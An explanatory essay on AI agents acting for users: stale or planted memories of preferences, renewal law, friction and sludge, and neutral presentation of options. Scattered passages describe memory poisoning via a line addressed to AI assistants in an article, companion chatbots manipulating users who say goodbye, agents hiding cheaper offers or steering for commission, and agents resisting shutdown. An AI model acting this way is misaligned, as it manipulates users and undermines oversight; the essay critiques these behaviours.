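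The user made a real choice, nothing around it has changed, and the agent has stated the difference. But deleting branches on the server affects colleagues who may still need the code, and the user may not be able to undo it alone. The deletion therefore differs too much in kind and scale to be presented as carrying on. The agent should stop after the local branches, list the server branches with their authors and dates of last change, and ask which to delete.

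The word "continuing" makes the mistake easier to make. The command, branch names and purpose are nearly the same in both steps, so a reviewer looking for evidence of approval will find plenty. The important difference is where the deletion takes effect, and this may show up as only a few characters in a long command, so comparing the consequences of the two steps is more reliable than comparing their wording.

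### Consent carried over from memory

The note that this user "prefers to stay with the current provider" fails the first condition because it came from a complaint about one botched switch.

Models seem quick to write such notes. In experiments in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users mentioned during an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Three of the five models recorded this in their notes every time, and the other two did so 99% and 78% of the time. For three models, a memory describing the user this way made later answers 7 to 12 percentage points more likely to omit critical information than irrelevant notes did, even though the user hadn't asked for less information.

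A note may not even come from the user. In the same experiments, a news article contained one visible line addressed to AI assistants. After summarising the article, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line as the user's preference every time. A seller could presumably try the same with a line such as "this customer prefers automatic renewal", and the agent would later find it among the user's saved preferences.

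Even a preference the user stated can go out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 long-running preferences in records of what people engaged with online. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. An agent that asked about every remembered preference would therefore mostly waste the user's time, but one that never asked would be wrong fairly often.

Once a preference has changed, an old note can be worse than no note. In an experiment in *TEPA* (2026), agents received new feedback that reversed a user's earlier preferences. An agent that kept all its old notes and added the new ones succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent without any memory. One reason is that the old note is still about the right subject, so the agent keeps retrieving it. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a user who used to like predictable outings had more recently described exploring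 unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. When the user asked whether to buy tickets for a six-hour tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, the agent retrieved both facts but based its advice on the old preference.

OpenAI's October revision covers some of these problems. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model should not save a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. In one example, an agent pays the user's bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed. The user authorised the payments, but the change is a common sign of fraud and would make almost anyone check before paying.

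Another example in the revision, which 日本時事新聞 describes, concerns a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation either to ignore the earlier request and order the cake or to refuse outright. The assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. This is sensible because the user made the earlier request to influence later ones, whereas the complaint about the botched switch had no such purpose.

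The agent could say where its note about the provider came from: "Last year you told me that switching had gone badly. Should I still prefer your current provider, even at £8 more?" The user can then see how little evidence supports the preference.

### Whether stating differences brings fatigue back

One objection is that no two situations are identical, so an agent that has to point out every difference will send so many messages that people stop reading them. OpenAI made a similar point in the 2025 rule, warning that too narrow a scope could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

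The reply is that only material differences need stating. A rough rule is that a difference deserves a line if

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the user would decide otherwise if they knew, L is what they would lose if the agent went ahead anyway, and c is the value of the time they spend reading the line. Suppose a line takes three seconds to read and the user values their time at £12 an hour, so c is one penny. If bread costs 5p more this week and there is a 1% chance that the user would refuse it, the expected loss is a twentieth of a penny, so the agent can leave the line out. If there is a 10% chance that the user dislikes the other brand of oat milk and would waste a £2.20 carton, the expected loss is 22p, which justifies a line. For the internet contract, a 30% chance of losing £132 a year by not switching makes the expected loss almost £40 a year.

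Nobody could estimate these numbers precisely, but rough estimates are enough when the results are so far apart. The agent should still give the total for the basket now and then, since many 5p increases can add up to an amount the user would want to know about.

Stating a difference also interrupts the user less than asking about it. The agent can include the line about oat milk in a confirmation it would send anyway. A separate question makes sense mainly when the action would be expensive or hard to undo and the user might well say no.

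A harder problem is that the agent decides which changes are material. It may misjudge the user, and a company that earns a commission on renewals has a reason to build an agent that treats price rises as immaterial. It would help to require the agent always to mention, at a minimum, a higher contract price, a longer commitment, a different seller, new payment details, and any effect on other people. This would add a few unnecessary lines but leave less to the agent's judgment.

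The user may not read the line. A new price is harder to miss in the question itself, as in "Renew at £38, up from £30?", than at the end of a paragraph that follows "Shall I renew as usual?", because the user has to read the question to answer it.

### What the law requires before a renewal

Good evidence shows that a well-placed comparison can work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ran trials with more than 300,000 insurance customers and published the results in 2015. When the price had risen sharply, showing last year's premium next to the new one prompted 11% to 18% more people to switch or negotiate. Since 2017 the authority has required insurers to show both figures at renewal. After several renewals, insurers must also suggest that the customer shop around, which partly addresses small increases that add up.

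Many other renewal rules also rely on notices, but the timing and content of those notices differ. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has rules for broadband, phone and pay-TV contracts. France and California have broader laws on contracts that renew automatically.

| Rule | When the customer must get the notice | What it must include |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 10 to 40 days before the minimum term ends | Current price, price afterwards and the provider's best deals |
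| Financial Conduct Authority | Before the insurance renews | Last year's premium and the new one |
| France | One to three months before the deadline for refusing renewal | The option not to renew |
| California, contracts of a year or longer | 15 to 45 days before renewal | The coming renewal and how to cancel |

Under Ofcom's rule, a user with three weeks left on a broadband contract should get this notice at about the time they ask the agent for help. It would include the £38 and the provider's own best deals, but not the £27 offer elsewhere. Since July 2025, California has also required notice of a price change 7 to 30 days before it takes effect. In France, a customer who didn't get the notice in time can leave free of charge at any point after the renewal, which gives the seller a good reason to send it.

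Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets more general rules for subscriptions, with exceptions for some sectors. Traders must remind customers before a free or discounted trial turns into a full-price contract, and periodically after that. Customers also get a new 14-day cooling-off period when a trial ends or when a contract renews for a year or more. In 2025 the government postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

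American federal law requires online sellers to disclose the terms and get express consent at the start, but it doesn't generally require renewal reminders. The Federal Trade Commission proposed annual reminders in 2023 but left them out of its final rule a year later. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

In Germany, most consumer contracts signed since March 2022 can renew automatically only for an indefinite period, which the customer can end with a month's notice. The user in the example could still pay £38 through inattention, but for a month or two instead of a year. This rule has an advantage over a reminder because it also protects people who never read one.

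An agent could undo much of the benefit of a reminder. These laws apply to the seller, who can usually comply by sending a clear email on time. An agent that manages the user's inbox might file that email as routine, accept the renewal and report "Internet renewed as usual", so the user still hasn't seen the price. A human assistant who did this would probably have breached the duty to inform, but it is much less clear who owes the user that duty when the assistant is software.

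## When friction protects people and when it traps them

Suppose the user finds the £38 renewal on a bank statement and tells the agent to cancel it. The agent replies that the provider has been reliable, asks whether they'd rather keep the contract for now, and makes them confirm twice. A question or two would have helped before the agent renewed the contract, but now the questions just make it harder to leave.

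Friction before a high-stakes or irreversible act gives people a chance to catch a mistake, but friction on refusing, leaving or undoing makes mistakes harder to correct and is usually sludge. The same prompt can have either effect. "Are you sure?" protects someone about to wipe a disk, but it mostly hinders someone cancelling a magazine, who could subscribe again in two minutes.

### A refuse button one click away

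A little friction can change many people's answers. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them cookie pop-ups during their normal browsing. Some pop-ups had "accept all" and "reject all" on the first page. Others had only "accept all" there, so refusing meant opening a second page. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22.0 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website and by 23.1 points when it was a banner people could ignore.

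Each person saw every design several times, so the result is stronger than you might expect from a sample of 40. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so they were probably better than most people at finding a hidden button. When the researchers later showed them a chart of their answers, 25 of the 40 said the answers didn't fully match what they wanted, and the reason they gave most often was the design of the pop-ups.

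People rarely looked past the first page, where 93.1% of their interactions took place. An agent's message is like that first page. If it leaves out the £27 contract and ends with "There are other offers, let me know if you'd like to see them", many users will never see that contract.

Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites in 2019. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and only 12.6% made refusing as easy as accepting, although European law already required it.

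### Leaving Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sued Amazon over its paid Prime membership. Quartz reported that, according to the complaint, customers could join in one or two clicks but had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to leave. Amazon called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war, and used it from 2016 until April 2023. The FTC (2023) also alleged that executives had slowed, avoided and reversed changes that would have stopped people from joining by accident, because those changes hurt profits.

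According to Vice, internal documents that the news site Insider received showed that cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad began. Although six clicks take less than a minute, people who meet fifteen options can pick the wrong one, think they have finished when they haven't, or leave it for another day. The 14% is a before-and-after figure, and some members may have changed their minds for good reasons when the pages reminded them of the benefits. This makes it weaker evidence than the pop-up experiment, though it comes from a real product that people were paying for.

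Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial began, so no jury decided whether the FTC's account was right. According to the FTC, the company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 each. Amazon must also let customers cancel Prime by the same method they used to join, and give them a clear button for declining it, which can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon said it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

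The same standard would suit agents. If a user can start a subscription by typing one sentence, one sentence should be enough to end it. The number of clicks matters less when an agent does the clicking, since it could get through a process like Iliad in seconds. Most of the remaining friction comes from the agent's own messages. A question like "Shall I leave you on the more expensive plan, then?" makes refusing sound foolish, much as Amazon's button did.

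### The American "click to cancel" rule

The United States has no general federal rule that leaving must be as easy as joining. The FTC adopted one in 2024, but the appeals court struck it down because, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the FTC had not completed a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The objection was procedural, so the FTC could still adopt a similar rule if it did the analysis.

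The ruling brought back a 1973 version of the rule that covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, such as book-of-the-month clubs, the seller announces a product and sends it unless the customer says no. In March 2026 the FTC restarted the rulemaking with a notice that contained no draft rule and asked whether a new rule was necessary, the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports.

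The FTC brings cases under its general powers and under a 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. That law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges, but it doesn't define "simple." Cities can also act on their own, as New York did when it adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, *click to cancel*).

All of this concerns what lawyers call negative options, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as sales terms under which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. An agent that writes "I'll renew on Friday unless I hear from you" treats its user's silence the same way. But the rules apply to sellers, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that only buys things for its user.

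### When a chatbot answers a goodbye

What a chatbot says can make a conversation harder to leave, even when leaving takes no extra clicks. AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps reply when someone says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

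In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random. The table shows how long people stayed after four of those replies.

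| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hook: it wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity kept people talking after the hook, and anger made them write back after the more forceful replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a review of 250 conversations where people wrote again after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, as if they didn't want to offend the chatbot.

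The participants said goodbye because a message told them their time was up. Some may have been glad to carry on, and 98 seconds is a small loss. A separate study, in which people read and rated the replies, had a more worrying result. The clingy and forceful replies made people more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hook did neither, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that tracks cancellations and complaints would therefore have good reason to drop the clingy and forceful replies but keep the hook.

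Nobody in these studies was using an agent for chores, and an agent that handles broadband contracts has less reason to plead. But it could easily adapt the hook by saying "Before I cancel, there's something you should know," which forces the user to reply before the agent will do what they asked. If leaving costs £60, the agent should say so straight away: "Cancelling today costs £60, or nothing if you wait until 3 March. Which do you want?"

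The user may also want to stop the agent itself. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec requires models to actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down. An agent that argued against being switched off would not meet that requirement.

Leaving a service is sometimes irreversible. Closing a photo account can delete ten years of pictures, so the argument for an easy exit conflicts with the argument for a pause. It usually helps to separate stopping the service from deleting the data. The company can end the charges at once and keep the photos for another month. The user can then leave with one request and still have time to recover any photos they had forgotten about.

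### Pauses before a commitment

The evidence for protective friction is fairly good, though much of it comes from outside AI. In 2013, Jason Adelman and colleagues published a hospital trial of two ways to stop clinicians from entering orders in the wrong patient's record. A pop-up that showed the patient's identity and needed one click to confirm reduced such errors by 16%. Making clinicians type in some of the patient's details reduced them by 41%, but took several seconds each time.

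Users had to confirm the same thing in both checks. Typing worked better because nobody can do it without looking at who the patient is, whereas clicking soon becomes automatic. An agent about to pay a new recipient could similarly ask the user to type the amount. This would be very annoying for groceries but reasonable for a house deposit.

Pauses can also help people who know what they are doing but may regret it. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues reported in 2022 on an experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive. Of every 100 prompted posts, users deleted 9, revised 22 and sent 69 unchanged. People who got these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who didn't, a modest gain.

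In a six-week trial with 28 Facebook users, Yang Wang and colleagues added a short countdown before each post appeared. Some users found the delay useful because it gave them time to fix or withdraw a post, and some found it annoying.

The most relevant study for agents, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, tested ways to stop people from accepting bad advice from an AI system. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a system that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the advice, make their own choice first, or wait half a minute. People in these slower versions followed wrong advice less often, although they still followed some of it.

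However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their mistakes most. The pauses also helped people less if they didn't enjoy thinking hard, even though these people may have needed the pauses most.

Users disliked the pauses that helped them, and in the companion study they didn't blame the app for the hook. Companies that tune their products to user ratings could therefore remove useful friction and keep the harmful kind. Measuring how often people later reverse or regret a decision would be a better guide, though it takes longer.

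### When an agent should ask

If an agent pauses to ask about everything, people stop reading the questions, so it needs a way to decide which steps are worth asking about. The idea of calculating this goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft assistant. LookOut read the email a person had just opened, estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting, and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with its best guess filled in.

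Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the assistant acted and whether the person wanted it to. When the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, his equations amount to this:

act if P(wanted) > H / (H + B)

An assistant should act when the probability that the person wants the action is above H/(H + B), where H is the harm done by an unwanted action and B is the benefit of a wanted one. If an unwanted calendar window wastes 5 seconds and a wanted one saves 20, the assistant should open the window whenever that probability is above 20%.

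Asking first is usually less annoying than doing something the person doesn't want, but less helpful than simply doing something they do want. So asking is best when the probability that the person wants the action falls between two thresholds, with the assistant doing nothing below the lower one and acting above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an interruption is more disruptive when someone is concentrating, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email.

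These equations have no separate term for a person who says "yes" without noticing what they are approving. For an agent, it is worth adding one. Let p be the chance that a step is unwanted, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, h the chance that the user would catch the problem if asked, and c the cost of interrupting them. Then:

expected cost of going ahead = p × L

expected cost of asking first = p × (1 − h) × L + c

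Asking is cheaper when

p × h × L > c

For example, a hotel booking might have a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost the user $200. If the user takes a minute to answer a question and values their time at $30 an hour, c is $0.50. The best available figures for h come from Anthropic's testers, who refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The true figures may well be higher for a hotel booking, which is easier to judge than a command.

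If h is 17%, asking is worth 0.02 × 0.17 × $200 = $0.68, which is more than it costs. If h is 5%, asking is worth only $0.20, so the agent would do better not to ask. The break-even value of h is 12.5%.

Each question may also make the user less attentive to the next one. If h falls from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, it drops by about a quarter of a percentage point per request. With 50 similar bookings still to come, one extra question would reduce their total value by about $0.48. That nearly doubles the cost of asking, bringing it above even the $0.68 gained by asking a fresh user. This is an upper estimate, because the testers' results don't prove that repetition caused the whole decline. Still, an agent that counts only the minute each question takes is probably asking too often.

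### What to do when asking doesn't pay

The rule only compares asking with going ahead, and both may be bad, so it doesn't show that an agent with a tired user should just go ahead. Going ahead with the booking has an expected cost of $4.00, compared with $4.30 for asking the tired user. If the booking is worth only $3 to the user, the agent shouldn't make it.

It would also be perverse to treat the user's fatigue as permission to stop asking, because an agent could lower h itself by asking 50 pointless questions and then be free to stop asking about anything. A low h is better seen as a sign that the questions aren't protecting anyone and that the agent needs some other way to protect people.

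The table compares the options for handling the same 2% risk of losing $200. The assumptions about undoing, reviewing and capping are invented to show how the comparison works.

| What the agent does | Assumption | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a tired user | User catches 5% of errors | $4.30 |
| Goes ahead | No protection | $4.00 |
| Asks a fresh user | User catches 17% of errors | $3.82 |
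| Doesn't act | Step was worth $3 if wanted | $2.94 |
| Puts the step in a plan | User catches 30%; a $2 review covers 20 steps | $2.90 |
| Goes ahead with an undo | User notices half in time; undoing costs $10 | $2.10 |
| Goes ahead under a cap | The most it can lose is $50 | $1.00 |

An undo works well because the user can judge an actual booking more easily than a proposed one. On these numbers, a room with free cancellation would be worth up to $1.90 extra. But the user has to hear about the booking, and the undo has to be easy to use. An undo that takes four pages and six clicks, as canceling Prime did, would help far fewer people. Some things can't be undone, such as an email the recipient has already read.

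Reviewing a whole plan interrupts the user only once for many steps, and people seem to take plans more seriously than single requests, but things can change after the review. A spending cap places the least burden on the user of any option in the table because it works even if the user never looks. However, it doesn't prevent losses other than money, and it doesn't distinguish a wanted $45 purchase from an unwanted one. The options also work well together. An agent could get approval for a plan, stay under a cap and prefer refundable bookings, then ask again only if it would have to break one of these limits.

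Not acting is the safest choice when the step matters little or the loss would be severe, but it can still have consequences. If the agent leaves the internet contract alone, the provider renews it at £38. In such cases, the agent should at least tell the user that it has stopped and what will happen next.

Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar and let the person fill in the rest. An agent could likewise find the hotel, complete the form and leave the user to confirm the booking. If nobody answered LookOut's question, it treated the silence as a no and politely gave up. That rule is much safer for an agent that can spend the user's money than going ahead unless the user objects.

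### Slowing people down for their own good

Some users will object that they asked for an assistant, not a guardian. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good, and an agent can do this just by adding a pause.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man who is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn the man and then let him decide.

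Much protective friction is easy to defend because it helps users do what they meant to do. For example, an agent's question may reveal that a user is about to pay the wrong person. Friction is harder to defend when the user knows the facts and the agent merely disagrees. Someone may be happy to pay £38 because they hate having engineers in the house. The agent can mention that this costs £132 a year more than the other offer, but raising it again the next day is an attempt to wear the user down.

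OpenAI's revised Model Spec takes much the same view. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". But it also says the model can point out, where appropriate, that a user might regret sending an angry email. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value behind this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A warning can strengthen that ability, as long as the model then sends the email if the user still wants it sent.

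Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably an obvious case, since almost anyone would accept a single "Do you want to sleep on it?" A user who sends angry emails every week and regrets most of them is a harder case. If the agent asked every time, the user would soon start clicking through the prompt, and if it refused to send the emails, it would take the decision away from the user.

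The agent could offer the user a rule that holds such emails until morning. Some people want friction of this kind. In an experiment in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers a savings account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% opened one. After a year, savings had grown much more in the group that got the offer than in a control group. So even friction that keeps people from withdrawing their own money can protect them if they chose it. But 72% turned the account down, which is a good reason to offer such rules and not impose them.

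Companies can also use protection as an excuse for friction. Amazon could have described its cancellation pages as a helpful reminder of what members would lose. One way to check is to ask whether the company would slow people down just as much if the pause cost it money. If a broadband company's agent makes customers take a day to reconsider before leaving but signs up new ones in a minute, it is protecting the company's revenue.

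## What a neutral presentation of options could mean

A broadband company could defend an agent that puts renewal first by pointing out that some option has to come first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein open *Nudge* with a version of this argument, using the example of Carolyn, who runs school cafeterias and finds that the position of the food changes what children eat. She could arrange the food to make the children best off, to match what they would pick on their own, to earn the most profit, to favour suppliers who bribe her, or at random.

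Each of these options influences the children. A random order might give some schools healthier lunches than others for no good reason. Matching what children would pick on their own may be impossible, because what they pick depends on where the food is. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that since Carolyn will influence the children anyway, she should try to do them good.

### What the argument proves

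The argument proves that every list has an order and that something happens when nobody answers, as when the provider renews the internet contract at £38. But it doesn't prove that every arrangement is equally acceptable. Carolyn has to choose some order, though she can refuse bribes, and the broadband company can avoid ranking plans by how much it earns from them.

Sunstein accepts this. He has written that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable", but he rules out nudges with illegitimate aims and thinks officials should be transparent with people. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts even the claim about inevitability. He argues that reliable framing effects are hard to find, so many choices can be worded in many equivalent ways with roughly the same results. He also thinks Sunstein stretches the term "choice architecture" too far by including things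 nobody designed, such as a sunny day.

The point about the rainforest matters little for agents, because a company built the agent and can change how it writes. The point about equivalent wordings is more useful, because the influence an agent can't avoid may be small for some users and large for others. A user who knows they want the cheapest contract, for example, will probably pick it wherever it comes in the list.

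An agent can also vary the order of options so that each comes first equally often across many messages, although any single message has to put one first. It can avoid setting its own default by asking "Renew, switch or cancel?", but the provider's default still applies if the user doesn't answer.

So a neutral presentation can't be one without any influence. It could still meet one or more of four narrower standards.

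| Standard | What it requires | How an agent could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Accepting and refusing take equal effort and are equally prominent | One "yes" renews, but switching takes two |
| Invariance | Changing only the order, labels or default does not change the outcome | More users renew when renewal comes first |
| Fidelity | The user gets what they would choose if they were informed | A user who would prefer the £27 offer renews at £38 |
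| Freedom from an agenda | No aim of the agent or its maker affects the presentation | Renewal comes first because it earns a commission |

### Symmetry of effort and prominence

Symmetry is the easiest standard to put into law, because a regulator can count steps and compare buttons. California's privacy regulations, for example, require the path to a more private option to be no longer, harder or slower than the path to a less private one. This rule applies when a business asks for consent to use personal data, and when people exercise rights such as refusing the sale of their data.

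In the regulations' examples, a choice between "yes" and "ask me later" fails because it has no way to say no. A banner that puts "accept all" next to "preferences" fails too, as does a "yes" button in a more eye-catching colour than the "no" button. A design that impairs people's choices can break the rules even if the business didn't intend that effect. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined American Honda $632,500 for several violations, including making visitors to its website take two steps to turn off advertising cookies but only one to turn them back on.

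An agent could easily make the "ask me later" mistake in conversation by asking, "Shall I renew now, or remind you tomorrow?" The question sounds considerate, but it leaves out switching and cancelling.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a broader rule, Article 25, which forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lets the European Commission issue guidance on three practices in particular: making some choices more prominent, asking again after someone has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. The article excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It also applies only to platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so a personal agent that publishes nothing would probably fall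 outside it.

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly to AI systems, bans deliberately manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Paying £11 a month too much for broadband would probably not count as significant harm.

In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online lottery did not get valid consent to cookies from entrants who left a preselected box ticked. This was partly because nobody could tell whether they had read the text beside the box, or even noticed it. An agent that treats silence as a "yes" has the same problem. The ruling is about cookies and personal data, though, not purchases.

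EU and British consumer law requires sellers to get express consent for extra payments. A customer who only failed to untick a box can get the money back. This should protect the user from having to pay for the £5 security package on the order page. But if the agent asks, "£32 a month, including security. Shall I go ahead?" and the user says "yes", the seller could argue that the user gave express consent. The agent's question may weaken a protection the user would have had without an agent.

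The European Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on manipulative design. The Commission consulted the public in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so new duties are probably years away.

Most of these rules are less symmetrical than they seem. California lets a business make refusing easier than consenting, and *Planet49* doesn't forbid a box pre-ticked for "no". Lawmakers decided which side needed protection and set a minimum for that side. That makes sense for selling personal data, but an internet contract has no obviously protective option, because renewing avoids a week offline while switching saves money. An agent therefore needs to treat both options equally, which is more than the law requires.

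### Invariance to order and labels

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described invariance in 1986 as a basic condition of rational choice. Two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. For a group of users, this means that

P(x | f) = P(x | g)

A neutral presentation could mean that the share of users who choose each option stays the same under any two presentations that give the same information. For example, the same share of users should choose to switch whether the agent lists switching first or last. Exact equality is too much to expect, so a practical definition would allow a small difference.

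People break this condition even when the stakes are high. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, participants read about a custody dispute between a parent who was average in every way and one who had strong good and bad points. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the parent with the strong points. When he asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% chose the same one. If the wording of the question made no difference, the two figures would add up to 100%. Participants probably looked for reasons to award custody in one version and reasons to deny it in the other, and this parent offered more of both. An agent that asks "Which of these can I rule out?" may therefore get a different result than one that asks "Which do you want?"

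A developer can't guarantee that users will make the same choice however the options are presented, but it can work towards an agent that does. If the agent recommends renewal only when the provider's page lists renewal first, that is a fault in the agent, and the user's psychology doesn't excuse it.

Invariance should require people's choices to stay the same only when a change in presentation adds no information. A label like "smart choice" ought not to affect what people choose, but one that gives them a relevant fact, like "cheapest over 12 months", ought to. Order is harder to classify, because a user who knows that the agent puts the best match first learns something from the order.

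Invariance also doesn't reveal what the agent left out. If the agent never mentions the £27 offer, the outcome may be equally bad in every order.

### Fidelity to the informed user

For Thaler and Sunstein, a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". A presentation meets this standard if the user makes the choice they would have made with the relevant facts, enough time and no default. Nobody can observe that choice directly, so the closest evidence is what similar people choose when they have time to compare, or how often users later reverse what they agreed to.

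The phrase is ambiguous. In a 2018 article, Sunstein distinguished cases by what people want beforehand. Some people have a clear preference, such as paying less, and a good presentation helps them act on it. Some have a self-control problem, such as putting off a call to the provider for most of a year, and would welcome a push. Others would be content with either result, or would come to prefer whichever option they ended up with. Someone who has no firm view on whether a free weekday is worth £11 a month could be happy either renewing or switching, depending on which the agent suggested.

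In that last case, the agent can't use fidelity to decide what to do. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a stronger objection in 2016. They argued that economists often assume, without good evidence, that inside each person is a rational agent whose preferences would appear if the errors went away. Their objection seems too pessimistic about internet contracts, where most people can say whether they care about price. It is more convincing for decisions like whether to move abroad, where people may work out what they want only by deciding.

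A single default can't match the preferences of people who want different things. In *Deciding by Default* (2013), Sunstein argued that personalised defaults could offer much of the benefit of active choice without the effort. But they require a lot of information about each person, and people whose defaults follow their past choices may learn less and try fewer new things.

Koralus describes a case where personalisation might help. Warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, who needed them most, and a larger effect on people without that problem, who disliked the labels. Sunstein has since suggested that AI could direct such nudges to the right people, as long as someone guards against bias, manipulation and illegitimate aims. Similarly, an agent with access to a user's calendar could suggest switching if the user is at home on Tuesdays and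 renewing if the user never is.

### Freedom from an agenda

A presentation of options is free of an agenda if it would stay the same when a different option made money for the agent's maker. For example, an agent that puts renewal first when its maker earns a commission on renewals should still put renewal first when its maker earns a commission only on switching. People can apply this definition without knowing what a model or a company intended. It also allows the agent to recommend its maker's product when that product is the best choice.

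The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed neutral presentation in two rules. One said that the model must not pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI or any other company that provides language models. In the example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money, and mostly wants coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough. Telling this user "You should definitely upgrade!" would break the rule.

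The other rule prohibited the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering included hiding relevant facts, "selective emphasis" and psychological manipulation. This definition covers much of what an agent does when it decides which drawbacks to mention.

Neither rule did much to address the aims of the business that runs the agent. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its agent not to mention other shops and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products. When a customer asks whether the agent can sell them a competitor's product, the model complies with the Spec by saying no and offering to describe similar products from Acme. This is reasonable in Acme's own shop, where customers expect a salesperson. It would be much less reasonable for an agent that users think of as their own, and both agents could run on the same model.

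The October 2026 revision puts more weight on what the model should do for people. Newsroom America reports that it adds defaults on supporting human agency and keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user seems likely to welcome it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A broadband company may therefore still have a good deal of room to promote its own plans.

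Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should change people's minds only in legitimate ways, such as giving evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution also says that Anthropic's own interests should get no special weight when Claude gives advice, and that businesses can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against its users.

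The disclosure check works well for agents. An agent can easily tell a user "I put renewing first because it's the least work", but would find it hard to say "I mentioned the engineer first because you give up on anything that needs an appointment".

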